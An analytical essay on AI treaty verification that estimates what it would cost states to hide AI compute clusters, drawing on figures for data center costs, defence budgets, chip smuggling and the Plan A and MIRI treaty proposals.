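# Whether the cost of hiding AI data centers deters great powers or only smaller states

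## What hiding an AI cluster costs, and why the answer matters for a treaty

An international agreement to limit AI would in practice be largely about chips. Developers train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from only a handful of factories, so most proposals start with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight such proposals and finds much the same measures recurring: monitoring the chips that states declare, tracking new chips from the factory onwards, and searching for any that remain hidden. No agreement of this kind is in force.

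A state could sign any such treaty, declare most of its chips, and hide a cluster, meaning a group of AI chips working together, by leaving it out of the declaration. Hiding a cluster costs more than building one openly, because secrecy rules out the cheapest sites and the quickest ways of building. If it cost several times as much, that might deter every state, or it might deter only smaller states, which here means every country, rich or poor, other than the two great powers of AI, the United States and China. Those two own or control most of what a treaty would have to restrain, so one that relied on cost to deter cheating could fail to restrain the countries that matter most.

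### How large a frontier cluster is

An AI cluster consists of chips housed in racks of servers, with a network of switches and cables joining the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one training run. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 8,192 chips need 292 switches. The cluster also needs a building, a very large power supply, and cooling equipment.

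The largest AI data center in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts it at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the most its computing hardware can draw. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Cooling and other overheads would bring New Carlisle's total to around 1,240 MW, based on the multiplier of 1.2 that Epoch AI applies by default to Amazon's sites. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

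Power is only a rough guide to a cluster's computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and an H100 can perform about 990 trillion of them a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. The size of a training run is also measured in FLOP, as the total number of operations it took.

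In September 2024, the largest site held about 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 that several sites would each hold 1.0 to 1.1 million by late that year, with the capacity of the largest site doubling every seven months. A site of this size costs tens of billions of dollars; Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports an Epoch AI figure of $35 billion for New Carlisle.

### Two agreements that a hidden cluster would break

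Whether a hidden cluster counts as large depends on what everyone else may have. Two proposals show how far apart the answers can be.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task), published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The draft would also forbid any cluster above 16 H100e outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

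The counting rules are strict. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a site, if fast enough links join them, or if they work on a job together, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would already exceed the limit. The authors describe their numbers as best guesses that would need more study. The two limits do fit together, though, as a little arithmetic shows. If chips spend half their peak capacity on useful work, a cluster needs this long to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP:

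| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 4 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 23 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 5.6 hours |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 34 minutes |

A cluster of the permitted size would have to run for years to break the rule on training, while a cluster of 1,000 H100e, about a thousandth the size of the largest site in late 2026, would break it within a month.

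A party that secretly trained a model above the cap would not necessarily get ahead, because the draft leaves existing AI systems in use, and the largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five hundred times the cap. Repeating one of those runs from scratch would take more than three years with 10,000 H100e and about four months with 100,000 H100e, though better training methods could reduce the compute needed. Still, with a cap this low, a hidden cluster a tenth the size of today's largest would be a serious asset, because no other party could lawfully respond with its own training run above the cap.

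The second proposal lets the legal limit on AI capability rise over time. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this course, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a forecast. Under the terms set out in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into licensed data centers that each side can audit. They also cap how capable AI may become and raise the cap together, at the same rate, until they pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans.

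*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes the plan's first steps in more detail. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training pauses while negotiations continue. Training then resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.

A hidden cluster would violate Plan A by being outside the licensed sites. It would give its owner less of an advantage than the same cluster would under MIRI's draft, however, because Plan A lets the declared data centers keep growing while the hidden one stays small. The plan deliberately restrains progress in algorithms and lets the lawful stock of chips expand. A reply from the team under the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A* explains that "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute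 doesn't". A covert project, meaning the whole secret effort around a hidden cluster, can use published research but cannot get chips that way. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict chips heavily and let progress in algorithms slow as a result. A hidden cluster of any given size would matter more under that variant.

The cluster size that matters may also shrink over time under either agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that a dangerous capability may need less computing power as methods improve, so a smaller site would be enough for a violation and more states could build one. A government that would be deterred today by the cost of hiding a cluster might later need to buy and hide only a much smaller one.

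### What secrecy adds to the bill

The concealment premium is the cost of a hidden cluster divided by the cost of the same cluster built openly. A premium of 1 would mean that hiding adds no cost, and a premium of 3 would mean that it triples the cost.

Most of that bill is for hardware. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), IT equipment makes up the large majority of a data center's capital cost and sells at similar prices worldwide. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* assumes that hardware accounts for around 80% of the total cost of ownership. This puts a limit on what an awkward site can do to the premium. Suppose a state pays the usual price for its hardware and that secrecy multiplies every other cost by some factor k. Then

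premium = 0.8 + 0.2 × k

If everything except the hardware costs five times as much, the premium is only 1.8, and at ten times it is 2.8. For the premium to reach 5, the building, power, cooling and staff would have to cost 21 times what they cost in the open. If a hidden cluster does cost several times as much, a large part of the difference is therefore likely to come from hardware, such as chips bought through middlemen at a markup or spares to cover for machines that technicians cannot easily reach. If secrecy doubled the hardware bill and raised everything else fivefold, the premium would be 2.6.

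Hiding an AI cluster costs money, and it also slows construction, because a state that must avoid notice cannot use every contractor or build at full speed. It limits the cluster's size, since a larger site needs more chips, power and people, each of which can reveal it. It also lowers efficiency, so the same chips do less useful work in a day.

These losses multiply. A cluster that costs twice as much and does half as much useful work has a premium of 2, but each useful operation costs four times as much as it would in the open. Delay can set a hidden cluster back as much. As long as the largest open site doubles in size every seven months, a hidden cluster meant to match it but finished 14 months late would be only a quarter the size of the largest open site at that point. An agreement that froze open construction would spare a violator this loss from delay.

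How the penalties fall depends on where the cluster is. The literature discusses four broad kinds of hiding place:

- Underground sites, in mines or excavated cavities, leave the hardware within reach of technicians but require a good deal of construction.
- Sites inside other industry, in what look like ordinary industrial buildings, present the lowest barrier of the three single-site options that Teague and colleagues compare.
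- Underwater sites get their cooling almost free, but they make repairs very hard.
- Spreading the work over many sites avoids any single large building; Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

Researchers have studied the underwater case in the most detail, and it shows why efficiency can matter more than construction. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100e on the seabed. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW, and servers and switches would bring the total to roughly 150 MW, which existing submarine power cables could easily deliver. Maintaining the cluster would be harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about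 once every three hours, and many common faults in such clusters need a person to unplug or clean a part. On the seabed, a state would instead have to install a lot of spare equipment, and it would still lose time.

Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could hide a cluster at sea, and only by accepting "large cost and schedule penalties". They don't quantify those penalties, but suggest that the marine work is plausibly the largest single extra cost compared with building on land, and that mass-producing the steel capsules could one day remove part of the premium. There is even less published information on the price of hiding clusters underground, inside other industrial facilities or across many sites.

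Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the full extra cost of concealment for any kind of site. Multiples such as two, five or ten only illustrate how much a conclusion depends on that cost, and nobody has measured which is closest to the truth.

That leaves room for disagreement about who would be deterred. One view is that the United States and China could afford almost any plausible premium for secrecy, so the expense deters only smaller states. Others would answer that secrecy mainly limits great powers to fewer chips and smaller sites, and that money can't make up for this because the supply of chips is limited and larger sites are easier to find. A third view is that the expense matters little to any government compared with the risk of being caught and how the other parties would respond.

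## The case that great powers can afford it and smaller states cannot

Superpowers regularly pay for things that would bankrupt other countries, and a hidden AI data center may be one of them. On this view, even if hiding it added several times the cost of building it openly, the expense would be a small part of the American or Chinese budget.

The view depends on arithmetic: what a hidden cluster would cost in total, and how that compares with what governments already spend.

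### Why a costly site does not make an equally costly cluster

The earlier formula for the premium assumed that hardware makes up 80% of the cost and sells at its usual price. A more general version lets both vary. Let s be the share of the open price that pays for chips, servers and networking. Suppose a secret buyer pays m times the normal price for that hardware and, as before, k times the normal price for everything else. The concealment premium M is then

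M = s × m + (1 − s) × k

Suppose hardware makes up 60% of a data center's normal cost (s = 0.6). If the hardware comes at the normal price (m = 1) and everything else costs five times as much (k = 5), the total is 2.6 times the normal cost (M = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6). If the hardware also costs 50% more (m = 1.5), M rises only to 2.9.

Recent estimates put the real share somewhat above 0.6. The most detailed is in *Financing the AI Buildout* by the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), which prices a campus drawing 200 MW in total at $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure, so s = 0.68. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reaches the same share by a different calculation, with $30 billion of hardware in every $44 billion of capital cost. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA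 Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports figures for the newest generation from the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers: 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or 69% of the total.

Sources divide data center costs between hardware and site differently. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites Bank of America research that puts IT equipment at about 80% of capital spending. The share may also be growing. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia expects to earn about $40 billion from each gigawatt of data centers built with its newest systems, up from $25 billion with the previous generation and $18 billion with the one before. As hardware takes a larger share of spending, an expensive site matters less and a markup on chips matters more.

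With s = 0.68, paying double for hardware adds 0.68 to the premium, about as much as paying triple for the site, which adds 0.64.

Some evidence suggests that the extra cost of building on an awkward site is bearable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW data center in ten countries and found that differences in land, labour and construction costs had little effect on the overall result. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce the lifetime value of an American site by $441 million, from roughly $10 billion. However, their model compares ordinary commercial projects, so it cannot be used to estimate k for a secret one.

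### The price of two hidden clusters

One gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $41 billion on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, which count the power for cooling as part of the gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives $35 billion, based on figures from the brokerage Bernstein, while ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026) reports a range equivalent to $49–57 billion from Bank of America. The estimates differ partly because some analysts count only the power that reaches the computers.

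A cluster of 100,000 H100e costs roughly $5 billion. The largest sites of late 2026 hold very roughly a million H100e per gigawatt of IT power, so the cluster would need about 100 MW. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus comes to $49 million per megawatt of IT power. A state that could build only with H100s would pay at least as much. The chips would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, and the site would add another $2 billion because H100s draw more power for the same work.

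The table applies the formula to both clusters, with s = 0.68. The values of m and k are illustrative and range from no penalty to a severe one.

| Hardware price (m) | Price of everything else (k) | Premium (M) | 100,000 H100e | One gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | $5 billion | $41 billion |
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | $11 billion | $93 billion |
| 1.5 | 5 | 2.6 | $13 billion | $107 billion |
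| 2 | 10 | 4.6 | $23 billion | $187 billion |

Running the cluster adds little to the cost of building it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the operating costs of a gigawatt site at $0.9 billion a year, against $38 billion for construction. The Chinese financial site 金融界 breaks down Epoch AI's figures in *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), putting energy at $594 million a year and staff at $40 million. A state could pay its technicians ten times the usual wage for their silence, and the extra expense would still be small next to the cost of construction. But the staff figure covers only the people who keep the building running. The researchers who would design and train the models are a separate expense, which the formula leaves out.

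The larger continuing cost is replacing the hardware, which companies do every three to six years. If construction and equipment costs are spread over their useful lives, an open gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, 73% of it for servers and networking. With m = 1.5 and k = 5, a hidden site would cost about $21 billion a year for as long as its owner kept it up to date. In Epoch AI's model, the open site costs $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A state that wanted only one secret training run could avoid most of the continuing cost by never replacing the hardware.

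### How the price compares with what governments spend

A state that built its hidden cluster over three years, with M = 2.6, would have to spend about $4.4 billion a year for 100,000 H100e, or $36 billion a year for a gigawatt.

The American government requested about $1 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2026 and $115.5 billion for its civilian and military intelligence programmes. China announced a defence budget of about $250 billion for 2025, which most outside analysts think understates its spending. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates China's actual spending in 2024 at $314 billion and also covers Britain, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Iran. North Korea publishes no usable defence figure, so its row in the table gives the size of its whole economy, which South Korea's central bank puts at around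 $30 billion a year.

*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion in capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

| Yearly spending | Amount | Hidden 100,000 H100e | Hidden gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence, 2026 request | $1,000 billion | 0.4% | 4% |
| US intelligence, 2026 request | $115.5 billion | 4% | 31% |
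| China, official defence budget, 2025 | $250 billion | 2% | 14% |
| China, SIPRI estimate, 2024 | $314 billion | 1% | 11% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $740 billion | 0.6% | 5% |
| Britain, military, 2024 | $82 billion | 5% | 44% |
| Saudi Arabia, military, 2024 | $80 billion | 5% | 45% |
| Israel, military, 2024 | $46.5 billion | 9% | 77% |
| Iran, military, 2024 | $7.9 billion | 55% | 450% |
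| North Korea, entire economy | $30 billion | 15% | 120% |

This view is well supported for a cluster of 100,000 H100e. Either great power could pay for one with 2% or less of its defence budget, while Iran would have to give up more than half of its military spending for three years.

A gigawatt of hidden data centers would be a heavier burden for China than for the United States. It would take about 4% of the American defence budget, and the full $107 billion is less than eight weeks of capital spending by the four companies. For China it would take more than a tenth of military spending on either estimate, which is closer to the cost of a major arms programme than to a minor budget item. Beijing has spent similar sums before. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion of Chinese support for its AI supply chain since 2014, with up to $47.5 billion more announced in 2024.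 But that money was spread over a decade, and much of it went to building an industry China wanted anyway.

It is also possible to turn the calculation round and ask how high the premium would have to be before a state gave up. Suppose a government will commit no more than 5% of its yearly military budget for three years. If B is that yearly budget and C is the open price of the cluster, the highest premium it can bear is

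M = 3 × 0.05 × B / C

The United States could pay up to 30 times the open price for a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e, and China could pay up to 7.5 times on its official budget. The limit is about 2.5 times the open price for Britain and Saudi Arabia, and 1.5 times or slightly less for Israel. Iran's limit is about 0.2 times, so it could not afford the cluster even at the open price.

The 5% figure is arbitrary, but doubling it would double every country's limit without changing their order. For a cluster of this size, the plausible extra cost of secrecy would not change the decision for the United States, and probably not for China. It would not change Iran's decision either, because Iran could not afford the cluster even without secrecy. The extra cost could matter only for countries in between, such as Britain, Saudi Arabia or Israel.

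For a one-gigawatt site, the American limit falls to 3.7 times the cost of building in the open, and the Chinese limit falls to 0.9 times. Under the 5% rule, China could not build even an open site of that size from its official defence budget. It would have to treat the project as a national priority or find the money elsewhere.

### Smaller states that are not poor

Smaller states differ widely in what they can afford. In the table, Saudi Arabia looks about as able to pay as Britain, but military budgets understate what the Gulf monarchies can spend. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the largest state investment fund of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), each manage about $1 trillion. A gigawatt of hidden data center capacity, at $107 billion, would cost about a tenth of either fund, and 100,000 hidden H100e would cost little more than 1%.

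The UAE can also build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center there takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. They attribute this partly to officials who can order state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. The estimates leave out delays from the war with Iran, which has disrupted Emirati ports and raised insurance costs. Even so, a country with this much money and such direct control over its power supply could probably still build a hidden cluster at a 2.6-fold premium.

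Britain and Israel are borderline cases. Either could pay for 100,000 H100e if its leaders considered it vital, but it would have to cut something else from its defence budget. For a gigawatt, the cuts would be so large that both countries can fairly be called priced out. Iran and North Korea are priced out at both sizes.

The premium may also be higher for smaller states. A great power has its own contractors, engineers and equipment makers, and may already own chips that it could set aside. A country without such an industry would have to import nearly everything, often through middlemen. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, China 14%, and the European Union less than 5%. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. If a superpower paid the normal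 price for hardware and four times the normal price for everything else, its premium would be just under 2. A smaller state that paid double for hardware and six times as much for everything else would face a premium of 3.3. China is a partial exception, because export controls make the best chips scarce there at any price.

All this assumes that a violator needs a large cluster. Under MIRI's draft treaty, 1,000 H100e would be enough to break the cap on training within a month. If costs scale in proportion to size, that cluster would cost about $50 million openly and $130 million in secret. The secret cost is less than 2% of Iran's annual military spending and less than half a percent of North Korea's economy. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100e would cost $1.3 billion, which Iran could cover with 5% to 6% of its military budget over three years. At these prices, cost would deter almost no state.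 The claim that smaller states can't afford to cheat holds only for agreements under which a violator needs a cluster near the frontier in size, such as an agreement that lets declared data centers keep growing.

### Being able to pay and choosing to pay

A small budget share means a government could afford to hide data centers. Whether it would want to depends on what it expects to gain from cheating and what it fears if others find out, and the table doesn't include either.

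The formula also leaves out lost revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an open 100 MW data center with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or about $2.4 billion over a year at that rate. A hidden cluster of the same size could sell nothing to the public. In the first full year, its owner would give up revenue equal to roughly half the cost of building an open site, and perhaps more under a treaty, since a limit on chips would tend to raise the price of renting them. Governments often buy weapons that earn no revenue, so this hardly rules the project out, but it means that corporate spending on data centers is weaker evidence that great powers can afford to hide them.

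The corporate row is also misleading because the $740 billion is company spending, not American government spending. The companies invest in the hope of a return, and they increasingly rely on outside financing. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the four companies and Oracle to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their combined cash flow from operations for the first time. Banks, private lenders and property funds are supplying part of the difference, and they lend against rental contracts with well-known tenants. A covert project could not show a lender such contracts, so it would need public money or funds from a company willing to deceive its own investors.

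Funding a secret cluster with public money gives more people reason to notice it. Most of a defence budget is already committed to salaries, maintenance and weapons on order, so the cluster would compete for the much smaller part that is both flexible and classified. In the United States, a cluster of 100,000 H100e might fit within that part, since it would take 4% of intelligence spending. A one-gigawatt cluster would need $36 billion a year, more than the entire $33.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for military intelligence in 2026. Paying for it would force cuts across the agencies, and the officials who lost their programmes would want to know why.

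Congress would have to approve the money in some form. The government publishes only total figures for intelligence spending, and US law lets the defence secretary restrict reports on the most sensitive military programmes to the leading members of a few committees. The United States paid for the Manhattan Project, its secret effort to build the atomic bomb, without telling most of Congress. But that was in wartime, and the project broke no treaty. Legislators asked to fund a violation of an agreement that the United States had signed, and perhaps the Senate had ratified, would have a strong reason to object or leak.

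China's leaders face less scrutiny of their spending than America's do. The National People's Congress approves a defence budget with little detail and does not challenge it. The US Defense Department's 2024 report on China's military estimated that real spending was 40% to 90% above the announced figure, which would put roughly $95–210 billion a year outside the published budget. That money is already spent on other things, but the gap suggests that Beijing could also keep the cost of a secret cluster out of its published accounts. A one-gigawatt cluster would strain China's finances more than America's, but the Chinese government would probably find it easier than the US government to hide the payments from its own institutions.

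The Gulf monarchies may be best placed to keep such spending quiet. Their rulers control the investment funds as well as the budget, and no elected legislature can refuse them the money. Saudi Arabia or the UAE could afford a cluster of 100,000 H100e and approve it with few signatures, but would still have to obtain chips that other countries design and make.

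## The case that great powers pay in chips and scale, which money cannot replace

The formula for the concealment premium assumes that a rich enough state can buy hardware at some price, m, but this holds only while someone is willing to sell. Under a treaty that tracked every new chip from the factory, a government could double or triple its offer and still get no more chips.

On this view, secrecy hurts a great power mainly by limiting the size of its project. No amount of spending can bring a covert project close to the size of the open programmes it competes with, and it falls behind because computing power drives much of the progress in AI. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an American national project working in the open could assemble computing power equivalent to about 27 million H100 chips. The AI Futures Project's upper estimate of what China could hide is about a tenth of that.

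### How much China could hide under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's supplement to Plan A on covert projects estimates how many existing chips could go missing, since new ones would be under joint control. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most existing chips sit in data centers too large to hide. Sales records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can be used to trace most of the others, and a covert project could use whatever chips are still missing.

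The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, which leaves an estimated one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

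In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that useful work uses half of the chips' peak capacity.

| Hidden stock | Share of world total | Time to repeat the largest training run of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e (low end) | 0.1% | 58 days |
| 500,000 H100e (used in the scenario) | 0.25% | 23 days |
| 1.5 million H100e (median) | 0.75% | 8 days |
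| 2.8 million H100e (high end) | 1.4% | 4 days |

The median does not account for the chance that the United States later finds the chips. The 500,000 H100e in the scenario would be about half the size of the largest site of late 2026. That is small only compared with the lawful projects of 2029, which devote about 100 million H100e to AI research, 200 times as many. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert effort would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, also report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace.

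Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development and assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so four times the chips only double the pace. A covert project with a two-hundredth of the research chips would then advance about a fourteenth as fast from the same starting point. In Gan's model, the open frontier takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The covert project would need more than 20 years, assuming that it got no outside help and its stock of chips never grew. The square-root rule is an assumption, but a fairly generous one for the violator, whose project would be 200 times slower if pace rose in proportion to computing power.

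The estimate of the hidden stock's size is the weaker part of the argument. The top of the range is 14 times the bottom, and the research team reports that many of its members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain.

The percentages are also easy to misread. *Introducing Plan A* says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in audited sites, but the supplement gives its range as a share of the world's computing power. If China still had its 2025 share of about 14% when the deal began, 1.4% of the world total would be a tenth of China's computing power.

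### What the chip records leave out

Today's public records are less complete than those hoped for in Plan A. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder with further work, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

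A million chips is about 5% of the total, more than three times the share that Plan A predicts would go untracked. The bound is probably too high for any single project, because the missing chips must have many owners, and one state would have to gather nearly all of them to reach it. But it could also be too low, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and a government could take chips from a well-known company if outsiders were unsure how many the company had. Epoch AI's survey, which looked only for the largest data centers, found facilities holding 15% of the world's chips.

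Smuggling is better evidence of what a determined country can obtain. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

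Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends. It started with the nearly 300,000 H100e of diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of grey-market dealers by the volume each one probably handles, added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, and got 700,000. The final estimate combines the two, giving more weight to the first.

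The two figures agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about undetected diversion. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, based partly on similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two alleged schemes account for nearly nine-tenths of the diverted computing power on its list of known cases, so one more scheme of that size would change the estimates considerably.

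Very little of this trade appears in official documents. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying just 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS believes its count is almost certainly too low.

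These estimates count against the claim that money can't buy chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, the same markup the earlier cost estimates assumed. At those prices, China probably obtained more computing power than the covert project in the Plan A scenario has. Subtracting the 300,000 H100e in publicly alleged cases from the median leaves 360,000 that nobody has reported, or about 1.6% of the world total. That is slightly above the AI Futures Project's range.

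But those smugglers had easier conditions than a covert project would have under a treaty. Factories were selling millions of chips on the open market, so middlemen needed to divert only a small share. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there could advertise. The chips also went to many separate buyers, whereas a covert project would have to gather its share without drawing attention. Joint control of chip production would cut off most of this trade. The smuggling record is therefore good evidence that a great power could build a hidden stock at a bearable price before a treaty, but weak evidence that it could keep adding to the stock afterwards.

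### Why China could get chips that a rich smaller state could not

A state with a large stock of chips has more chips to hide and can more easily hide a given number among the rest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips that China has obtained by every route and arrives at about 2.8 million H100e. A companion article independently estimates the stock from the computing power that China's AI models need and reaches almost the same figure. China could put 500,000 H100e into a covert project by giving up about 18% of this stock, while a country with 100,000 H100e in total couldn't carry out a project of that size.

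The same percentage error also hides more chips in a larger stock. If outsiders overlooked 4% of China's chips, they would miss a cluster of more than 100,000 H100e, compared with 4,000 in a stock of 100,000. Such errors are quite likely in China's case. The companion article in ChinaTalk puts government surveillance, military-related and industrial uses together at 45,000 H100e. This is the article's least certain estimate, because military use leaves essentially no public trace.

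China also has its own chip industry. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, so Chinese companies hold some of the records that inspectors would need. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory and chip dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished processors) before export controls on them took effect. A state with such a stockpile could keep making some chips after foreign suppliers stopped selling to it.

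Koopmanschap and Barten judge that not even China could make frontier AI chips in a covert factory today, because the plants are too large and complex. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory. China's advantage comes from what it has already bought or stored and from publicly known factories. Placing inspectors in those factories would remove much of that advantage.

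The United States is in the strongest position. It has about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing and could set aside 500,000 H100e, only around 3% of its stock. Its companies also design most of the chips that everyone else wants. But a few large firms own much of the American stock, and a gap in one firm's holdings would be hard to explain.

The Gulf monarchies have the money for AI chips but would have to buy them abroad. Each purchase would leave a record with a foreign supplier, and the supplier's government could ask to see the chips. A Gulf ruler who turned to smugglers would compete with Chinese buyers for the same diverted chips and would have no domestic manufacturer to fall back on.

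Other smaller states have little public computing to draw on. Japan's Fugaku, one of the larger national supercomputers, cost £585 million according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That is less than a fifth of the price of an open cluster of 100,000 H100e, and Fugaku wasn't built from AI chips.

### How a hidden stock loses value

Some of the chips in a hidden cluster will fail. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that servers need about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips. For 500,000 chips, that is more than 31,000 repairs a year, or about 86 a day. Not every repair needs a new chip, but a project that couldn't get new ones would gradually have to strip some servers to keep others running. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make spares harder to set aside, because it counts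 broken and surplus chips as working until monitors certify their destruction.

The chips that survive also become less valuable as hardware and methods improve elsewhere. Parshall measures this with a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the continuous yearly growth rate of computing power per dollar, g_S of the efficiency of training methods, and g_I of spending. A training run longer than T isn't worth starting, because a developer who began later with better hardware and methods would overtake it.

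For a treaty like MIRI's, Parshall uses growth of 6% a year in hardware, 50% in methods and 3% in spending. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to about 0.49 a year, which gives a T of about two years. At today's much faster rates, T is only four and a half months. The same rates determine how quickly covert computing loses its value, so Parshall concludes that inspectors should aim to find a hidden cluster within two years.

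A covert project that can read everyone else's research keeps up on methods, though, and falls behind only as others' hardware and spending grow. The table applies Parshall's rates to a cluster that never receives new chips and compares it with what a developer starting afresh would have.

| Conditions | Value left after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Strict treaty, project cut off from new methods | 61% | 37% |
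| Strict treaty, project can copy new methods | 92% | 84% |
| Today's growth rates, cut off from new methods | 7% | 0.5% |
| Today's growth rates, can copy new methods | 21% | 4% |

The two-year window therefore depends mostly on the assumptions that methods improve by 50% a year and that the covert project can't copy them. If it can, a cluster hidden under a strict treaty would still have about 64% of its relative value after five years, because the treaty would also slow improvements in everyone else's hardware.

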